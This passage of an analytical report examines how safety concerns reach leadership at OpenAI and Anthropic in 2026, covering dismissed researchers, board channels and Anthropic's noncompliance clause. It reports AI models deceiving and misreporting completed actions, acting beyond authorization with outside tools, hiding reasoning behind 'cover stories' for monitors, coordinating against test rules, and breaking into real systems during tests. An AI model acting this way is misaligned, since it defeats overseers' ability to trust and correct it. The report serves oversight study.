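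OpenAI has another channel that might lead there. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, covers breaches of company policy, including security rules. AIWI reports that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, and that their review can involve senior leadership and potentially the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

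That policy was already in force in late May. It suits an employee who believes the company is doing something wrong, but the team that saw the message board may have thought only that a model was behaving oddly. The word "potentially" also means that someone must decide whether the committee hears about a concern. With little effort, OpenAI could make the committee less dependent on that person's judgment by sending it a list of every case in which an employee wanted to disclose something and was overruled.

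## OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026: staff warnings, a shelved release and three dismissals

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of a new model because it had done badly in safety tests and researchers had raised concerns. Two employees had earlier warned executives about weak monitoring, but they say their warnings changed nothing. In the same week as the cancellation, OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, who say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

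### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. On September 28, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had not met the company's standard in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) notes that The New York Times also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards.

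*消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Journal's report, describes two faults in the model. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had completed. It also went beyond what users had authorized, carrying on with tasks without permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services when doing so was risky. These faults are especially serious in a model meant to work alone, because someone who leaves it to repair a program overnight could return to a false report of success and changes they never approved.

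Researchers raised the problems during internal testing, and the company acted on them and explained its decision to a newspaper. Jain spoke for the company, but 杨 does not identify in the summary who made the decision. Leadership normally makes such decisions at OpenAI, so it was probably a senior executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay launches, may have ordered the cancellation, endorsed it or heard about it afterward. The case is good evidence that test results can reach leadership, but weak evidence on whether they reach directors.

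The result of a pre-release test is more likely than most findings to reach decision-makers, because somebody needs it by a certain date to decide whether to launch. Nobody had to make a decision about the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, and that finding apparently led to nothing. OpenAI also had a standard to compare Astra with, but no category for agents that organize themselves.

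The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was about to hold its developer conference, where it usually presents new products. But recent events also favored caution. The Hugging Face intrusion had been public for two months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman had agreed. It is unclear whether the same results would have stopped a release in a year without these events.

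Canceling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so even a strict test before launch would have come too late.

### Three dismissals

The Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organizations OpenAI had invited in. Both also studied monitorability, or how well people can detect a model's misbehavior by reading its reasoning. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

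On October 8 the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. The letter gives their account of each dismissal. The table combines it with their social media posts and OpenAI's statements, as reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

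| | OpenAI's reason | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| All three | A "pattern of misconduct" that broke clear policies on handling sensitive information; not retaliation for raising concerns | They acted within the company's working norms, and it has left staff guessing what the rules are |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, according to what he says OpenAI told him | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules for the inquiry |
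| Balesni | Only the general reasons above | He worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, discussed this with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email, according to what she says OpenAI told her | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

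OpenAI has disclosed little that an outsider could check. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of the complaint. Bot Mutiny reports that the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes a company statement from the day after the letter, alleging "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed.

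Some of the information may have been commercially sensitive. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least part of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An employer also has fair reasons not to discuss former employees' conduct in public. But an unspecified pattern of misconduct is impossible to rebut, and Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally.

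Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." The strongest evidence for this is circumstantial. Two of the three had helped outsiders examine an incident that badly embarrassed the company, and all three had posted publicly in September about safety or slowing AI development.

The September posts are weak evidence of a motive, though, because many colleagues openly held the same view. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" AI development, a term Wang had coined. OpenAI could still have singled out three prominent people for that opinion. But the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard both concern handling information, and Wang agrees that she opened the email.

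In the letter, the researchers also deny a rumor that they were the source for a September article in The Information about Astra and monitorability. They say the article harmed their own work on limits that several companies could accept. Others had apparently accused them of sharing a board-level memo. The researchers say OpenAI never raised that accusation with them, so they had no chance to reply.

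Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute. In both cases the company and its former staff disagree about what employees could share with outsiders. A written rule that predates the sharing would be better evidence than either side's memory. In Korbak's case, the relevant records are his messages and any instructions OpenAI gave him for dealing with METR. Wang's requests to IT and her note to the executive should have dates on them.

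### The response to the letter

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that staff can, under clear rules, raise concerns and work with outside safety groups. They feared that the company would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR.

OpenAI answered quickly. A research leader praised the three in an internal memo and agreed with their recommendations, and the company said publicly that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. But Bot Mutiny and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) do not mention any answer from the Safety and Security Committee or the other two bodies, so it is unclear whether any of them looked into the dismissals privately.

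The committee was well placed to do so. Balesni says he discussed his outside work with members of the board, and the committee could ask them whether that is true. It could also read the investigation file, which outsiders cannot. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either side's claims.

Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups, and withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were justified.

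If Bullock is right, a cautious employee at OpenAI should take a worrying result to their superiors or to the government. The dismissals could make even those options feel less safe. Some staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong will guess that they were dismissed for being difficult about safety. Morrison and Milliken described how such stories spread whether or not they are accurate. OpenAI promises in its policy to check for retaliation after someone raises a concern, but that is little comfort to an employee who expects the company to give another reason for dismissing them.

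So far the evidence of growing fear comes mainly from Korbak and colleagues, who no longer worked at the company when they described that fear and have an interest in the claim. But they had worked there until the previous week and presumably still had friends there. An anonymous staff survey from before and after the dismissals would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI could publish what staff may share with outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions, which would reduce the uncertainty without requiring it to discuss the three cases. Evaluators depend on candid conversations with staff, and an employee who fears dismissal will be slower to point out a gap in the data. If staff become guarded with both evaluators and managers, the company loses two ways of learning about problems.

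### The preparedness team

A dispute in August concerned OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

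After the article came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

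The two sides mostly disagree about the word "disbanded." Constantin notes that both agree the work is divided by subject, but argues that no single team now sees all the results together. The worry is reasonable, because a new model might be somewhat better than the last at both breaking into computers and improving AI systems. Each specialist might find their own result acceptable, even though a model that can do both is more dangerous than either result suggests. In her work on NASA, Diane Vaughan called this problem structural secrecy.

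OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain receives all the results and can put them together. Subject specialists may also understand a result better than a general team would, and a short reporting line means fewer handovers. But the arrangement depends heavily on one executive. Jain also explained the Astra decision, and Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A specialist who thinks that office has misjudged a result needs another route to the board.

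OpenAI canceled Astra two months later, which suggests that it could still stop a release after the reorganization. This evidence is limited because Astra failed on deception and unauthorized actions, while the dispute is about who assesses catastrophic capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

### The November account in Axios

On November 24 Axios published the broadest account of employees' fears, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff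 were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If models hide their reasoning, the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face intrusion will catch less, and staff may have no alert to pass on to leadership.

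Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills attributes that last complaint to employees of "frontier" AI companies without naming them, so it may apply more to one company than to the other.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. With its statement, Anthropic acknowledged a risk that the Astra decision did not address, since tests before release do not protect against a model that staff are already using.

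In the replies that Axios printed, neither company denied the main claim. Their leaders had said similar things in public. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by Amodei, wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Altman had praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Executives who say this have evidently heard the general warning. They may still not know the details, if they receive only short summaries of tests that alarmed the people who ran them, or they may know the details and disagree about what to do.

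### What anonymous sources can show

The Axios account is good evidence that some people inside both companies are seriously worried. More than two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees, and the companies' replies are consistent with much of what they said. The account is weaker evidence of how common the worry is. Twenty-five people would be only 0.5% of a staff of 5,000, but they would be half of those who know most if only 50 people had tested the strongest models. Readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth, and some of the sources may not have been employees at all.

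Anonymity is not good evidence of fear either. Staff would normally break their confidentiality agreements by discussing an unreleased model with a reporter, so most would ask for anonymity even at a company that welcomed dissent. Talking to a reporter also doesn't mean that the internal channels failed. A source may have first told a manager, who either didn't respond or listened fairly but wasn't persuaded. Others may have gone straight to the press because they wanted governments to act.

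The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and publicly warned about the race to build more powerful AI. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed, so at least one remaining employee felt able to speak openly. New York City's council speaker then invited Coxon to a hearing on October 5 and urged other AI whistleblowers to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). But Coxon's warning was about the direction of the industry, and a researcher who feels free to criticize the race in general may still hesitate to report that a particular model failed a test.

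A reporter who wanted to learn how warnings travel within the companies would need to ask each source whom they had told, when, and what answer they got. Twenty-five such accounts, even anonymous ones, would help distinguish executives who had not heard the warnings from those who had heard them and disagreed.

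## Clauses on reporting noncompliance in developers' safety policies

Anthropic has a formal procedure for staff who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's procedure requires it to tell its board about noncompliance reports, which are reports that the company may have broken the RSP.

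### How the clause developed

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) promised to write a policy for reporting noncompliance. The policy would let staff give anonymous feedback, with "an appropriate reporting chain." Anthropic set no date for it, but made it part of reaching AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

The same version created the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure that Anthropic carries out the RSP. Every quarter, the officer was to report any deficiencies to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The officer was to report substantial failures sooner. The policy therefore relied on the officer to tell directors about failures that the officer was responsible for preventing.

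By May 2025, Anthropic had added to the clause. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff could notify the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. They could report the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. The officer had to tell the board promptly about noncompliance that posed a material risk, but could leave minor cases for a quarterly summary. Most of these provisions probably date from October 2024, when Anthropic expanded the officer's duties. Its list of changes for the next two versions includes none to reporting.

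Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the new version, 3.0, staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic investigated and could not substantiate. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has the same clause word for word.

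The quarterly update is the most valuable addition. Under version 2.2, the officer told the board about "substantial cases" and overall trends, so directors relied on the officer's view of what was substantial. If directors now learn, for example, that Anthropic rejected eleven of twelve reports, they can ask to read some of the eleven. But Anthropic has not specified how detailed the update must be, and a bare count of reports would give directors much less to ask about.

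The duty to tell the board promptly became slightly narrower. It now applies once Anthropic has determined that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The board may therefore not learn of an alarming report that is still under investigation until the next quarterly update.

### One report, step by step

Suppose Anthropic concludes on September 1 that a model its staff use internally could sabotage the company's work, and that this risk is significantly greater than for any model it has publicly analyzed. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. On October 10, a researcher notices that the company hasn't published one.

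She may not be sure this is a breach. Perhaps the September conclusion was provisional and the 30 days have not started. She can begin with an informal inquiry, an option that Anthropic added to its reporting policy in February 2026 and made public in March. The addition is sensible because many people who would never file a formal accusation will ask a question.

If the answer does not satisfy her, she can file a report under the RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which Anthropic first published in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and directors, but it also seems to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate models. AIWI was still trying to establish which partners and contractors could use it. If the policy does cover outside testers, a tester at Anthropic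 in the situation Nathan Labenz faced at OpenAI would have a formal reporting route.

The researcher can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee described an earlier version of the process. The reporting page was public, so people could use it from a personal device or after leaving the company. They could upload documents, and they received a random password that let them return later to exchange messages with whoever was handling the case.

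That conversation matters because investigators nearly always have questions, and they can't ask the sender of an anonymous letter. But the employee conceded that the platform could do little for someone who was the only person who could have known. Our researcher is fairly safe if 200 people knew about the September conclusion, but if only five did, the officer could probably guess who wrote the report.

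By default, reports under the December 2025 policy went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Since February 2026, the researcher has been able to choose another executive. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds, and document the report and the findings, but the RSP sets no deadline.

Suppose the investigation ends on November 20 and confirms that the analysis is late. If the model has behaved well and the analysis only needed editing, the delay probably poses no material safety risk. The board will then hear about the case in the next quarterly update, perhaps in early January, nearly three months after the researcher reported it. If the late analysis would have revealed that the model was tampering with research code, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, so directors should know by late November. Anthropic may also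 tell the public in that case, but it does not have to.

The researcher may still worry about retaliation. Anthropic promises in the RSP to protect reporters from retaliation but does not define the term there. Firing her the week after she reports would be an obvious case, but a manager could also leave her off the next important project and give a plausible reason. AIWI notes that Anthropic's policy describes raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected, but could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. This matters because a company's promise protects an employee less if no court will enforce it.

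Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. A researcher who left in frustration could criticize the company without facing the kind of exit terms that OpenAI used until 2024, though she would presumably still have to keep its technical secrets.

AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that suggest caution about internal channels in general. In 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company. People who had done so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. The second figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is. If three-quarters of whistleblowers start internally, they would suffer about three-quarters of the retaliation even if internal reports were no riskier than others. Employers also cannot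 easily punish someone for a confidential tip they never hear about. Still, 95% is well above 75%, and reporting internally gives the company a chance to find out who the whistleblower is.

### The officer's conflicting duties

The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for someone who also investigates complaints. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, the officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive also jointly give final approval to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months.

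In the imagined case, the officer might have been responsible for getting the analysis out on time. The same person could then decide whether the 30 days had started and investigate the complaint that they had run out. The rule about reports on the officer's conduct exists for this situation, but somebody has to recognize that it applies. The researcher knows only that a document is missing and may not know who is responsible. Most serious breaches of the RSP would involve a decision that the officer approved or should have noticed, so it would be safest to send every serious report to a director as well.

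There are good reasons to keep the officer involved. The officer knows the policy better than anyone, while an outside investigator might need weeks to understand it, and the officer has the authority to fix a problem the same day. Most concerns are probably small, and it is useful to have an officer who answers them quickly. The employee who described the process in 2024 said that staff occasionally raised "just wanted to check" questions in the company's chat channels, and that colleagues would welcome more serious ones there too. The arrangement is weakest in the rare case where the answer would embarrass the officer or delay a valuable model.

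Critics have also objected to the alternative recipient for reports. In the 2024 account, someone who did not trust the officer could report to the board, but the board's contact for such reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When another participant in the discussion pointed this out, the employee agreed that contacting her about him might be uncomfortable and promised to suggest adding another director. In the meantime, the employee would have emailed a different board member.

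The policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 still sent reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the president. The February 2026 revision expanded the reporting channels, and the Responsible Scaling Policy now requires that at least one director receive these reports. But a president who sits on the board would satisfy that requirement. Anthropic could fix this by naming a director who is not an executive and has no family tie to one. This would add almost no work, since the director would presumably receive only a few reports a year.

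### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure most independent of management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic announced in 2023 that they would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must consult the trust before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy and brief it regularly on its models and their risks. It must also send the trust each Risk Report, along with staff comments on the report.

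In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust two further powers. Trustees can require an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Both the trust and the board must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors already create. The chief executive and the officer can approve other Risk Reports on their own.

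The trust has no role in the noncompliance clause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to send the officer's quarterly account of deficiencies to both the board and the trust, but the quarterly updates on noncompliance reports now go only to the board. Trustees might still hear of a case from a director, in a briefing or in the staff comments on a Risk Report, but Anthropic does not have to tell them. This gap is odd, because trustees choose directors and could learn a good deal from how the board handles such cases. Anthropic could close it by sending them the same update.

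By mid-August 2026 the trust had not asked for an outside review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It had held the power to request one for less than four months, so this is weak evidence that the trustees are passive. They could also have been satisfied with what they had read.

### Problems that came to light

Outsiders know very little about how often staff use the procedure. AIWI writes that Anthropic informally provided some information about the procedure's use during a review by METR, the evaluation group that later examined the Hugging Face incident. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to periodically release information on internal reports of possible noncompliance, but version 3.4 does not include this promise.

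Anthropic has, however, disclosed several failures, some of them clear breaches of the RSP and others arguable. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four areas in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks the RSP specified for testing a model's autonomy, arguably without making a required change to the policy first.
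- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of certain tests.
- It did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the RSP called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The third is the most worrying, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Staff had already recorded that weakness in an internal report on the model's capabilities, so they had reported at least one of these findings upward before the review. Anthropic does not say when anyone first noticed the problems or credit a noncompliance report with revealing them.

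The Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed the largest failure. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging.

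Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Most of the others came from attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62 that needed an explanation. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now considered other problems of this kind more likely to exist.

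There is a good case that the gap was noncompliance, though The Next Web does not describe it that way. Anthropic's October 2024 rules let it relax its ASL-3 filters for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users if it relied on access controls and monitoring instead. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. There was no monitoring either, because logging was off.

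A reporting procedure could have helped only if somebody had recognized the breach. An engineer may have known that the setting disabled the filters without knowing that contractors' conversations used it. A contractor may have received an answer that the filters should have blocked and assumed that this was normal. Meanwhile, Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 without considering the contractor platforms, and rated the risk as very low. It now thinks the risk at that time was low rather than very low. Any board member who relied on the February report was misinformed, though nobody seems to have hidden anything from them.

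Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks before anyone at the company knew.

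At least one of the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests also went unnoticed at first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of these incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth took place in January 2026 and that Anthropic did not discover it until August. The seven-month delay therefore looks like a failure to notice the incident rather than a failure to report it to leadership.

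Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that its tests were risky. In a follow-up letter in September, his office listed this among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully. A direct answer would help establish whether the company missed the danger or heard about it and carried on, as OpenAI's executives did when two employees complained about monitoring.

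These cases are a poor sample for judging the reporting procedure because they are mostly problems that Anthropic found by searching its own records or that outsiders pointed out. If an employee reported a breach and the officer fixed it within a week, the public would probably never hear of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has often criticized Anthropic, thought the August report reflected moderately well on the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he writes that Anthropic revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming, though his judgment assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

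### What still counts as a breach

Staff can report noncompliance only if the company may have broken a rule, so the reporting procedure weakens when Anthropic loosens its rules. According to GovAI, the original RSP committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but these are "not hard commitments."

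Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic could not keep training a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. An employee who saw such training go ahead could have reported a breach. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic misses a security goal in its roadmap and continues training, it has to discuss the missed goal in its next Risk Report. An employee would have grounds to report noncompliance mainly if Anthropic left the missed goal out of the Risk Report.

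Anthropic's handling of its October 2024 shortfalls shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It had a fair reason, since rushed tests can be worse than slightly late ones, but under the new interval a similar delay would no longer break the rule.

Mowshowitz objects more strongly, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new version is designed above all for flexibility. Anthropic's main defense is that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful competitors set the pace. Defenders of the new version also point out that openly changing a policy is different from violating it.

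Changing a rule is different from breaking it, but that difference does not help an employee who was relying on the old rule. If the company can change a rule instead of breaking it, the employee's best chance to object is while the board is considering the change, which the noncompliance procedure does not cover.

Version 3.4 still has firm rules. Anthropic must give the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. It must get an outside review if it withholds important information from the public about a model that can largely automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it must delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Many of the firm rules concern publication and approval, which makes breaches easier to prove. For example, an employee could show that Anthropic missed a 30-day deadline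 more easily than that a safeguard was not "adequate", which could take months to settle.

Even a rule about publication can be ambiguous. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by an outside critic, argues that Anthropic broke version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic gave launch partners access to Mythos weeks before it announced the model and published its assessment. It later gave access to 40 more organizations. The critic argues that no principled definition of a public release would include the 40 but exclude the launch partners.

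The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Anthropic had not defined "public release", and giving a model to selected partners is a common way to test it. If an employee had made the same argument in a noncompliance report, the officer could have adopted a narrower definition and rejected the report. But the quarterly update would still have included it, and a director could have asked whether the definition made sense. For disputes like this one, the duty to tell the board about unsubstantiated reports may be more useful than the duty to tell it about proven ones.

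### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Raising Concerns Policy, which it first published in October 2024 after that year's dispute over its exit agreements. The table compares Anthropic's procedure with the January 2026 version of OpenAI's policy and the company's hotline.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Suspected breaches of the RSP; other policies deal with other misconduct | Breaches of company policy, with AI safety concerns as a separate category |
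| Who handles a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a director must be among the recipients if it concerns the officer | Senior leadership may take part in reviewing a safety concern |
| Anonymity | Yes, through an outside platform | Yes, through a hotline |
| Protection from retaliation | A general promise in the RSP and a separate policy | A check 30 to 45 days after the case closes |
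| Telling the board | Quarterly for all reports; promptly for substantiated reports of material risk | The Safety and Security Committee may take part in a review |
| Feedback to the reporter | No deadline in the RSP | Acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days |
| Publication | Policy public since December 2025; Anthropic may announce serious cases | Policy public since October 2024 |

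Anthropic makes firmer promises about the board than OpenAI does, but weaker ones to the person who reports. Each could fairly easily adopt the other's stronger commitments. An employee who hears nothing for two months will probably conclude that reporting is futile, one of the main reasons for silence in Morrison and Milliken's research. OpenAI's deadlines address that problem, but an employee there can get a prompt acknowledgment and a timely update without any director learning of the concern.

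OpenAI's policy is also broader. An employee there can use it to report either a security lapse or a dangerous model, whereas an Anthropic employee has to work out whether the problem falls under the RSP. In December 2025 AIWI found the relationship between Anthropic's policies confusing, partly because the others were not public. Staff can presumably read them, but a nervous employee may give up if the first form they open is the wrong one.

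AIWI reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published their whistleblowing policies only in fragments or not at all, so they cannot be compared on the same points. The companies may have good internal channels, but outsiders cannot check whether their boards must be told about a report or whether an executive can close one alone. Publishing the policies also helps staff, since AIWI says many employees do not know that their company has a reporting system until they need it.

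AIWI gives Anthropic credit for publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is slightly generous, because AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July 2025, and a California law requiring large developers to have an internal reporting channel was about to take effect.

Publishing a policy is only the first of the levels of transparency that AIWI describes. To reach the second, a company would also have to publish how people use the system and what happens to their reports, with figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI considers this much better evidence of a culture in which people speak up than a policy alone. No AI company had reached the second level by December 2025, although Anthropic had promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally.

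If a company with 3,000 employees receives no reports in a year, it may have followed every rule, or its staff may not trust the channel. If it receives 40 reports and 38 are anonymous, staff are willing to report but probably afraid to be identified. If the anonymous share falls to half over the next two years while the number of reports holds steady, trust is probably growing. Readers could learn very little from a single year's total, which is a reason to start publishing early.

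### Alarming results that break no rule

A noncompliance clause works best when an employee can see that the company has broken a specific promise, for example by running tests late, omitting an analysis or failing to get the board's approval. Many of the most important findings do not involve a clear breach of this kind. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board. The agents were breaking the rules of a test, but the company was not obviously breaking any of its own rules. A team at Anthropic that saw the same thing would have little to put in a noncompliance report.

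In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to create ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall level of risk from its models. The governance section of version 3.4 contains no equivalent commitment. Staff can still talk to a manager or post in a chat channel, but neither route requires anyone to inform the board.

The Risk Reports partly fill the gap. Anthropic asks staff for comments on each one, and those comments go to the chief executive and the officer before they approve the report. The board and the trust then receive both the report and the comments. This is better than what reportedly happened to the assessment of Google's chatbot Bard, because a researcher's objection can reach directors even if the problem is played down in the main text. However, a researcher who makes an alarming discovery just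 after one report comes out could wait up to six months for the next.

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also tried a new check. It gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code to review whether a draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticized the complete removal of an incident that it described as among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

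A Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models has an obvious conflict of interest, as noted in the review. It could also miss a finding that nobody had written down. But comparing a summary with thousands of internal messages would take a person weeks, and the review included criticisms that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. Regular reviews of this kind could catch some of the softening that happens when managers summarize their teams' work.

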